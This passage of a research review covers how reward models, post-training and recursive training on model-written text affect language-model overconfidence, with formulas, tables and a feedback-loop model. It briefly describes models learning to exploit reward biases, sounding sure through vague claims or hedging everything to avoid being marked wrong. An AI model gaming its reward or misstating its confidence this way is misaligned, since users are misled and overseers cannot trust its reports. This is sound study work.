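Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had reward models compare two versions of the same answer, one with a confidence score between 0 and 3 and the other with a score between 7 and 10. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high confidence score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

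Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top scorer on a standard reward-model benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

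Reward models may also exaggerate the tastes of the people whose ratings they learn from. In Zhou and colleagues' data, raters chose hedged answers only 9% less often than plain ones. But the reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. A reward model's scores imply a probability that raters would prefer one answer to another,

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

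so a gap of 5.89 implies that they would prefer the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the scores came from short answers about capital cities and the ratings covered many kinds of text.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for five other features, including length, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models favored vague answers, which can be hard to get wrong even when they contain no hedge, such as "Exercise supports health." A model that learns to write this way would sound sure and still make few errors, because it would claim very little.

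### From the reward model to the language model

A biased reward model matters only if the language model learns its bias. Zhou and colleagues found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained on ratings did the reverse. Leng and colleagues likewise found that models gave higher confidence scores after such training.

The effect on calibration was less consistent. In Leng and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, ordinary training on ratings lowered the expected calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. On school mathematics problems solved step by step, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%, because it was already near the maximum. Mistral 7B gained little accuracy,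 and its calibration got slightly worse on five of the six question sets when it answered directly. Training on ratings that favor certainty can therefore raise a model's confidence and still reduce its overconfidence, as long as accuracy improves enough.

### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tested two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

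adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores 1 point above average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward, and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If the answer scores 1 point below average, the signs reverse, so stating low confidence raises the reward. On a set of common-sense questions, the second correction reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05, with slightly higher accuracy. The correction still depends on which answers the reward model scores as good.

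To correct the reward models, Fein and colleagues compared each model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, found the direction that separated them, and removed that component before the model computed a score. Afterwards, each model scored unhedged answers higher on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where it could not. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

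A related correction for stated confidence had to be applied more carefully. At full strength, it raised the correlation between one reward model's preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. It lowered the same correlation for another model from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on what users read is unknown.

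Some developers have a good reason to discourage hedging, because a model can avoid being marked wrong by calling everything uncertain. For image captions, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) allows a number of hedges that depends on the caption's length and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. A penalty like this discourages needless hedges, but it counts justified ones too.

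### How filtering and curated data weaken the text route

Before training on web text, developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and they can give extra weight to sources they trust. Suppose that 24% of pages contain AI text, and that these pages sound 4 points more confident than they would have without it, which makes the average page sound about 1 point more confident. If a filter removes 80% of the AI pages and mistakenly removes 5% of the others, the share of AI pages falls to about 6%, and the average increase falls to about a quarter of a point.

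Such a filter would not catch text that people wrote themselves after adopting a model's confidence. Quality filters could make the problem worse if they favour polished prose over forum posts full of "I think" and "not sure". In engineering papers, hedges have become rarer in abstracts but not in the main text, so training on full papers will preserve more of the authors' caution than training on abstracts.

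Checking a text's content may also fail to show what a model will learn from it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded any paraphrase that mentioned the animal or changed the meaning. A copy of the model trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral copy's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles and small or not significant for three other animals.

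If stated confidence can pass between models in the same way, removing overconfident sentences would not be enough to stop it. But Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and only with the same model as both teacher and student. Most AI text on the web comes from models other than the one being trained, and the evidence that hidden transfer happens between different models is mixed.

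### How post-training resets the way a model speaks

Post-training is probably the stronger check on overconfidence, because it comes last and acts directly on the model's answers. Xi and colleagues needed only 10,000 examples to remove most of the calibration error on new questions, a tiny amount compared with the text in a model's first training. Their method also shows that developers can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy again without finding better-hedged text. They can estimate how confident the model should sound from its internal activity, or from tests of how often its answers are right.

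False claims are harder to correct this way. When Xi and colleagues' model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, its confidence stayed high even after training, and the probe misjudged those answers too. A false claim that people repeat often and firmly on the web could have the same effect. Post-training would then teach the model to hedge when it is unsure, but would leave it confident in mistakes it has learned well.

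Nor does post-training always aim at honest confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward that makes a wrong answer cost more than "I don't know", which pushes a model towards caution. Other rewards lean the opposite way. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses one in which a model with a probability p of being right, which states a confidence c, can expect a reward proportional to

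(pk + 1) × ln(ck + 1) − ck

where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest when c equals p, so honesty is still the best policy. But with k at 10 and p at 50%, stating 20% costs the model about twice as much as stating 80%. A model that cannot judge its chances exactly will therefore do better to err on the confident side.

A model's first training may have a lasting effect on its confidence. Xia and colleagues found that later stages of post-training changed the ratio but generally did not move it from one side of 1 to the other. This is only slight evidence, given the ratio's weaknesses.

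### Why biased text need not produce an equally biased model

A model learns to predict text from its context, so it does not simply absorb the average certainty of its training data. It will predict more hedges after a sentence from a medical journal than after a tabloid headline. If tabloids become more confident and journals do not, the model can learn both styles, and post-training can select the cautious one. This is less reassuring when the overconfident text comes from AI, because assistants often wrote the web pages that most resemble an assistant's answers.

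Some experiments support the argument. Gisler and colleagues also had a neutral model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, then trained a copy of that model on 10,000 of the paraphrases. The copy's preference for dolphins did not fall. A model might learn more, however, from text in which the writer expresses an opinion than from paraphrases. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) trained image classifiers to imitate other classifiers, using blended images. One student was better calibrated than its overconfident teacher and just as accurate. Language models may behave differently, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, concludes that researchers have barely tested whether calibration passes from larger agents to smaller ones.

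Conversely, well-calibrated text can produce an overconfident model. Suppose an encyclopedia's writers check every claim against sources, write without hedges and are right 99% of the time. A model trained on the encyclopedia has to answer from memory, without those sources. If it remembers the facts correctly only 80% of the time but copies the writers' tone, it will sound far too sure.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a common form of post-training, in which a "student" copy of a model learns to imitate a "teacher" copy that sees extra information, such as a correct solution. On science questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from 90% to 97%. Its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, because it also learned some of the teacher's ability. Its overconfidence, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, therefore fell from 59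 to 48 points. Both training methods tested reduced overconfidence in both models and on both tasks, although the paper presents such training as a cause of overconfidence. When the researchers replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate, accuracy stayed about the same and mean confidence fell to 38%, which left the student underconfident by 12 points.

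## What repeated training on model-written text does to a model's confidence

When developers train each new model on text written by the previous one, small changes can build up. Most research on this recursive training concerns model collapse, in which rare content disappears and quality eventually falls. Far fewer studies have measured how it affects confidence.

### How a model collapses

The simplest example of collapse uses numbers instead of text. Suppose the original data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each round has three steps:

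1. Draw n numbers from the current bell curve.
2. Calculate their mean and variance.
3. Use the bell curve with that mean and variance in the next round.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this process destroys variety. In each round,

new variance = old variance × χ²ₙ₋₁ / (n − 1)

where χ²ₙ₋₁ is a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor that multiplies the old variance is 1 on average, so the expected variance never changes. Yet in any single run the variance eventually shrinks to zero, because rises and falls of equal size don't cancel when they are multiplied. A factor of 0.5 followed by a factor of 1.5 leaves only 75% of the original variance.

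With 100 numbers per round, the variance typically falls by about 1% a round. After 100 rounds the standard deviation is typically about 0.6, and after 1,000 it is below 0.01. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the sample size, so with a million numbers per round, reaching 0.6 would take about a million rounds.

Words disappear in a similar way. If each round's text is a random sample based on the previous round's word frequencies, a word that occurs once in the original has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, while a word that occurs 30 times has a chance above 99%. Hedges such as "may" are common, so random sampling would take a very long time to remove them. If "may" makes up 1% of the text in one round, it will also make up 1% of the next on average, so random sampling alone gives no reason to expect text to become more certain.

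Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that language models can degrade too. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that. Over several rounds, the models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Later models produced more passages to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

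### Why keeping real data prevents collapse

Replacing all the old data in every round is unrealistic, because old web pages mostly stay online. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on test stories rose each round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The original stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps even when people didn't write it.

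We can calculate the difference for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. The table shows each error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 1 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, but i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | At most 1/i² | At most 1.6 |

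With accumulation, the total does not exceed π²/6 (about 1.64), however many rounds follow. Without the original data, adding more synthetic data slows the growth of error but cannot stop it. The limit is not guaranteed for every kind of model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a more realistic case, in which new real data keep arriving along with synthetic data and developers can't tell them apart. After t rounds, the distance between the model and the true distribution is at most proportional to

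t^(−min(p, α))

ignoring a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. Here α is the share of real data among the new data in each round, and p describes how quickly the model would learn from real data alone. For many simple estimates p is 0.5, so learning would be about as fast with 60% real data as with 100%. With only 10%, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Halving the bound on the error would take about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when p is the limit.

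Wang and colleagues also trained a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. Without real data, its output lost nearly all variety, but with 10% real data, the output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting real text. For the bell-curve example, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and so does a share that shrinks towards zero slowly enough, although learning slows down.

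Developers who can identify synthetic data can do better still by giving it less weight. Suppose they estimate an average from equal amounts of new real data and synthetic data from the previous round, and give the real data a weight w. After many rounds, the error variance settles at

[w² + (1 − w)²] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

times what the new real data alone would give. Equal weights bring this to 0.67, and the best weight, 0.618, brings it to 0.62. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, found the same best weight, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, for several kinds of model. Synthetic data help here because they preserve information from earlier real data that the developers no longer have.

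### Narrower output and overconfidence

A model can lose variety without becoming overconfident. If it used to name its story heroes Lily, Tom or Amara and now names them all Lily, its stories are duller, but it has made no false claim. If it used to name Canberra as Australia's capital 70% of the time and Sydney 30%, and now always answers Canberra, it has become more confident and more accurate.

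Narrowing causes overconfidence when a model settles on one answer without getting better at choosing the right one. Suppose that on many questions with two possible answers, a model gives its favourite a probability of 70%, and the favourite is right 70% of the time. The model is well calibrated. If random resampling continues until only one answer to each question remains, the chance that an answer survives equals its original probability. The favourite survives on 70% of the questions and the other answer on 30%. Accuracy falls to

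0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

while the model's internal confidence rises to 100%, so it becomes overconfident by 42 points.

Few real systems would collapse so completely. Studies of collapse usually measure how varied a model's output is or how well it predicts real text, and neither shows how the model's confidence compares with its accuracy.

### Five rounds of self-training

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, researchers at BRAC University in Bangladesh measured this comparison directly. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and ran the following loop five times:

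1. The model answers 3,000 trivia questions once each.
2. The researchers train it on its own answers, right or wrong, going through them twice.
3. The resulting model answers the same questions in the next round.

They tested each model on 600 other multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its top option, after correcting for the model's bias toward certain answer letters. The experiment therefore concerns internal confidence rather than the confidence stated in a model's answers to users.

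The original model was right on 57.3% of the test questions with an average confidence of 96.3%. It was already overconfident by 39 points, and its confidence could hardly rise further. To make a rise visible, the researchers first calibrated the model by adjusting its temperature, a number T that controls how spread out its probabilities are:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for option i. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together without changing which option is most likely. The best T averaged 10.5, which would turn a confidence of 99.99% into about 71% on a question with two options. The researchers chose T on half the questions, measured confidence on the other half, then swapped the halves. They kept the original T for the later models so that a change in the gap between confidence and accuracy would reflect the self-training.

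| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Overconfidence after calibrating the original | About 0 points | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The figures for the later model are averages over three runs. Accuracy and overall discrimination (AUROC) barely changed, but the model became noticeably overconfident. It also got about 96 of its 120 most confident answers right, down from 104. AUROC hardly reflected this drop because it gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, including pairs in which the model had little confidence in either.

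A user who checks only the answers a model seems unsure about would therefore miss more mistakes. But the overall rise was only about one point per round, even though the model was trained only on its own output and nobody corrected it.

### Why exact samples should not raise confidence

Self-training does not have to make a model surer. When a model trains on an answer y, the training process changes its parameters θ to increase log p(y), the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. If the answers are exact random samples from the model's own distribution, the average direction of change is

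Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ, and the sums run over all possible answers. The probabilities of these answers always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

A question with two answers makes this easier to see. Suppose the model gives A 70% and B 30%. Training on A raises the model's score for A relative to B by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. A comes up 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average push is

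0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

On average, the frequent small pushes towards A exactly balance the rare large pushes towards B. A particular set of samples can still move the model either way, but its confidence does not systematically increase.

The standard loop in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* broke this balance by truncating the samples. Like many text generators, the software kept only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total of 95% and discarded the rest. If A has a probability of 96% and B 4%, the software always writes A, so the model keeps getting the small pushes towards A without the rare large push towards B. One token had a probability of at least 95% at 73% of the steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds, so truncation removed more of the model's uncertainty as the model became more confident.

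Training on the same answers twice also broke the balance. Suppose the model gives A and B 50% each, and the software happens to draw A. After the first pass, the model might give A 60%. A new sample would then have a 40% chance of being B, which would push the model back toward B. Reusing A instead pushes the model further toward A, so it learns to repeat an answer that was drawn by chance.

The researchers tested both explanations by tracking the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it is zero when one token is certain. The table shows the share of entropy the model kept in an average round.

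| Training method | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated samples (standard) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact samples | 85.6% |
| Two passes through half the answers, truncated samples | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated samples | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact samples | 100.3% |

Repetition had the larger effect. Two passes through half the answers preserved less entropy than one pass through all of them, even though both took the same number of training steps, so the benefit of a single pass does not come only from training less. With one pass and exact samples, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the calculation. The researchers ran that version only once. The resulting model was underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice test, so keeping the entropy of generated answers constant does not guarantee that confidence on other questions stays calibrated.

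Shumailov and colleagues also departed from exact sampling by using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, and they trained each model for five or ten passes over its data. As Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI*, common ways of generating text favour probable sequences. Much AI text on the web may therefore be less varied than exact samples would be. If many people published the same answer, training on all the copies would have much the same effect as training on one copy several times, though removing duplicates first would limit that effect.

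### How remedies for collapse affect confidence

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to unfamiliar text. They proposed that training should ignore tokens the model already finds very probable. Their loss function, truncated cross-entropy, is

loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token and γ is a threshold such as 0.9. A related function, focal loss, multiplies −log p by a power of (1 − p), so tokens count for less as the model becomes surer of them. With a power of 2, a token at 90% gets a weight of 0.01 and one at 50% gets 0.25.

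In tests that mixed new human text with a growing amount of synthetic text, models trained with truncated cross-entropy tolerated about 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. The researchers describe the problem as overconfidence, but they measured knowledge and performance, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. The correction can also go too far. In their bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

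*Temperature, Not Knowledge* compares these and other remedies over five rounds. All overconfidence figures start from the calibrated original model, and negative values mean underconfidence. The last two columns give the calibration error with the original T and with a new T chosen without using any correct answers.

| Change to the loop | AUROC | Overconfidence (points) | ECE, original T | ECE, new T |
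|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 4.9 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass per round | 0.727 | −1.7 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −1.9 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Reward for higher entropy | 0.715 | 0.0 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −13.2 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −6.9 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half the answers from the original dataset | 0.720 | −19.0 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

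Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy reward and a single pass kept the model close to calibrated but did not significantly improve discrimination. Focal loss and two samples per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. None of the changes had much effect on accuracy.

Reference data, the standard protection against collapse, had the largest effect on confidence. When the researchers replaced half of a calibrated model's answers with the correct ones from the dataset, the model became underconfident by 19 points. It had given many of those answers low probability, so learning them spread out its probabilities. Without the initial calibration, the same training reduced calibration error by 0.072, because the original model was so overconfident. Reference data may therefore counteract growing confidence as well as the loss of variety, although short, correct trivia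 answers are a cleaner source than ordinary web text.

Some researchers have proposed preventing collapse by keeping only the synthetic answers a model is most confident about, and have proved that this works under certain conditions. But it can also make overconfidence worse. In a single run, training on the more confident half of the answers left the model overconfident by 4.6 points, whereas training on a random half left it underconfident by 0.3 points. The filter had removed the answers that would have lowered the model's confidence.

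### Recalibrating without correct answers

Adjusting T again could undo most of the change in confidence. Choosing T normally requires questions with known answers. The researchers instead measured the average entropy of the calibrated original model's probabilities on the test questions, which is how spread out they were, and chose T for each later model to match it. For all but one remedy, the resulting ECE was within 0.01 of what they could achieve using the correct answers.

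Recalibration also worked on Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family. After training on reference answers alone, its ECE was 0.247 with the original T and 0.057 with the new one. Recalibration can also be combined with focal loss, which improves discrimination. With both, AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop with a new T.

Restoring the old level of entropy works because accuracy hardly changed during the experiment. It would make a later model underconfident if that model were 10 points more accurate, and overconfident if it were 10 points less accurate. Adjusting T changes only the probabilities, so developers would still have to train the model to put its uncertainty into words.

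### Models that try to improve themselves

Developers often train a model on its own output to improve it. A common method is to have the model attempt problems with known answers, keep only the correct solutions and train on those. The training data then contains none of the model's mistakes, so the model might learn to assign high confidence to every solution that looks like its own.

In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on mathematics problems. They measured confidence by asking a model whether its answer was correct and taking the probability it assigned to "yes". Their own method also trains the model to label its solutions as right or wrong, so its mistakes become useful training examples. The table shows ECE for the original models and after three rounds of each method.

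| Model | Original | Correct solutions only | With right-or-wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Training on correct solutions alone clearly worsened calibration in only one of the six models, Qwen3 4B, although Yeom and colleagues describe a substantial loss. The other five changed little, and Qwen3 8B improved slightly. Labelling mistakes gave better calibration than training on correct solutions alone in the four larger models, but worse in the two smallest.

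A model can also try to improve an answer without training, by criticising and revising it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 7B and a small reasoning model do this repeatedly on MMLU questions. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were less accurate than before. This effect stays within one conversation, so it could reach a later model only through the answers people publish.

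Huang and colleagues also trained both models on examples of self-correction. This improved Llama 2's calibration but worsened the reasoning model's, so their results don't support a general rule that self-improvement makes models overconfident. It is also unclear when to recalibrate, because their abstract recommends doing so after every revision, while their results and conclusion favour recalibrating once, at the end.

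### What happens with many models and human writers

All of these confidence experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The main comparison of remedies used one 1.7-billion-parameter model and a single set of test questions, with three runs of most versions. The models trained on short answers or worked solutions, whereas web text contains long arguments, quotations and hedges. A larger model that learns mainly from other sources could change much less.

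Models trained on web text also learn from the output of many other models. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analysed networks of models that train on one another's output. A small disturbance dies out if the models use little enough synthetic data and no cycle of models amplifies it. Training on shared output also makes the models more alike. Wei and colleagues tested their theory on images and simple numerical data and did not measure confidence. If confidence behaves similarly, an unusually overconfident model would become more moderate by learning from better calibrated models, but those models would become more confident by learning from it.

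In the self-training experiments, nobody read, edited or selected the answers between rounds. A person might correct a mistake, add a hedge or publish only the answers that sound most convincing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out such choices, as well as text that people and models write together.

In their theory, if human-written text has a constant bias, recursive training converges on that bias instead of the truth. Human text would therefore offer little protection against overconfidence if its writers had already become overconfident by consulting models. If their writing later became better calibrated, the models could recover too, but the theory does not guarantee that they would recover any faster than the writing improved.

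## Whether the steps add up to a self-reinforcing loop

Each step of the proposed loop can pass on some overconfidence, but usually not all of it. No experiment has tracked confidence through every step, so a simple model is useful for working out what the separate measurements would imply together.

### A linear model of the loop

The following model is this report's own illustration. It has one equation each for users, public text and the next language model:

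h = h₀ + a(m − h₀)

c = (1 − s)h₀ + s(h + r)

m′ = (1 − w)p + wc

Five of the quantities are levels of overconfidence, in percentage points, and two more are influences on those levels:

- m is the overconfidence of the current model, and m′ that of the next one;
- h is the overconfidence of users, and h₀ that of people with no exposure to a model;
- c is the average overconfidence of public text;
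- p is the level that post-training alone would give a model;
- r is the overconfidence that models add when they rewrite text.

The remaining three quantities are between 0 and 1. Uptake, a, is the fraction of the way users move from h₀ to the model's level. The share, s, is the proportion of public text that users write with this extra confidence. The weight, w, is how much public text, as opposed to post-training, determines the next model's confidence.

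Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

m′ = (1 − w)p + w[(1 − sa)h₀ + sr] + wsa × m

Only the last term depends on the current model. If that model becomes 1 point more overconfident, the next one becomes wsa points more overconfident, so the loop gain is w × s × a. When the gain is below 1, overconfidence settles at the level where m′ equals m:

m* = {(1 − w)p + w[(1 − sa)h₀ + sr]} / (1 − wsa)

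Suppose that h₀ = 4, a = 0.5, s = 0.4, r = 3, w = 0.3 and p = 20. The gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the model's overconfidence settles at 15.32 / 0.94 = 16.3 points. Its users' overconfidence settles at 4 + 0.5 × (16.3 − 4), or about 10.1 points. If one model were 10 points above the 16.3-point level, its successor would be 0.6 points above it, and the next model 0.04 points above it.

The table shows where other values lead, with h₀ at 4 and r at 3 throughout.

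| Case | w | s | a | p | Gain | Model | Users | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.06 | 16.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| No affected text | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| Better post-training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.06 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Very strong links | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.73 | 18.9 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong links, no affected text | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

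Users can stay overconfident even if overconfidence does not keep growing from one model to the next. When no affected text reaches the next model, users are still overconfident by 9.6 points because post-training makes every new model overconfident again. Letting that text through adds only half a point. Lowering p from 20 to 5 reduces users' overconfidence to 4.6 points, so in this example a developer would achieve far more by calibrating the model than by cleaning its training text.

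With w, s and a all at 0.9, the loop has a much larger effect, raising users' overconfidence from 5.4 points to 17.4. Overconfidence still settles, but a disturbance of 10 points takes eight generations to shrink below 1 point.

That result is partly built into the equations, because the product of three shares that are each at most 1 can't exceed 1. If all three were exactly 1, overconfidence would grow steadily by r, or 3 points, per generation. Faster growth would require a step that amplifies the overconfidence it receives, such as users who become more overconfident than the model they consult, or a model that exaggerates the tone of its training text.

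### Which values have evidence behind them

| Quantity | Value in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 4 | Measured by Sun and colleagues, on one set of questions |
| a | 0.5 | The same experiments imply 0.2 to 0.5 |
| s | 0.4 | Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 24% of web pages |
| r | 3 | Belem and colleagues measured the direction, but the size in points is an assumption |
| w | 0.3 | A guess |
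| p | 20 | High compared with the 9 points that Michael and colleagues found on average |

The uptake estimate compares people's overconfidence before and after they saw a model's answer. The models in that experiment were overconfident by about 22 points on average. Among people who saw only the answer, overconfidence moved 23% of the way from its starting level to the models' level. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, it moved 49% of the way. An uptake of 0.5 therefore describes a model that displays its confidence as a percentage, which chat assistants rarely do.

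The 24% figure for AI text is an imperfect measure of s. It leaves out pages that people wrote themselves after adopting a model's confidence. At its recent rate of growth, the figure would reach 40% in about two years. But Visokay and colleagues attribute roughly four fifths of the growth to sites that few well-connected sites link to, and developers may give those sites little weight. The figure also includes text that a model wrote entirely, which carries the model's own overconfidence rather than the user's. If half of the affected text were entirely model-written, the gain in the main example would rise from 0.06 to 0.09, and the model would settle at 16.7 points.

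Post-training could raise or lower p. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small part of a model's internals that responds little to whether the answer is correct, and suggests that post-training may strengthen this tendency. Developers can also train it away, as earlier experiments with calibrated examples showed.

Nobody seems to have measured w, the change in a model's overconfidence per unit change in the overconfidence of its training text. A developer could estimate it by training one model on a body of web text and another on a copy with some of the hedges removed, then giving both the same post-training. The estimate would be the difference in overconfidence between the models divided by the difference between the two versions of the text.

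If a is 0.23, s is 0.24 and p is 9, with the other values unchanged, the gain is below 0.02. The model settles at 7.8 points and its users at 4.9, less than a point above people who have never used a model.

### How changing behaviour could alter the gain

The linear model's shares are fixed, but people's habits may change as they use AI. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had to do two simple tasks with a chatbot chose to use one for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. If such habits last, s and a could both rise. Feedback has the opposite effect, since users who discover a model's mistakes learn to discount its confidence.

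Users may also influence p, through the ratings that developers use in post-training. Suppose that users who have become more overconfident also reward assurance more, so that each extra point of h raises p by k points. The gain becomes

a × [ws + (1 − w)k]

With k at 0.5, the gain in the main example rises from 0.06 to 0.24, and the model settles at 19.1 points. Ratings could be a stronger route than public text because they act directly on post-training. But a runaway loop would require k above 2.7, and there is no direct evidence that overconfident users reward confident answers more than other people do.

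Even with a gain above 1, a model's overconfidence would stop growing once it equalled the model's share of wrong answers, although that limit is much higher on hard questions.

### A bias that passed from people to an AI and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested part of a loop with people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

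The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified new groups of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time. Next, 50 new participants judged faces, saw the network's answer after each judgment, and could change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they used the network and 61% of the time in the last of six blocks with it. The bias grew from 3 points in the first group of participants to 11 points in the second, which implies a gain well above 1.

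Most of the amplification happened inside the network. To find out why, the researchers trained it again on labels with different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels (points) | Bias of the network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
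| Random answers, slightly more often "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

Because the labels were random, the faces had no relation to the answers. The network could learn only that "sad" was slightly more common, so its best guess was always "sad". A system that gave each answer as often as it appeared in training would have kept the bias at 3 points. Language models can amplify a bias in a similar way when software discards their less likely words, as in the self-training experiment at BRAC University. If writers word 53% of doubtful claims firmly, a model that always picks the most likely wording could word all of them firmly.

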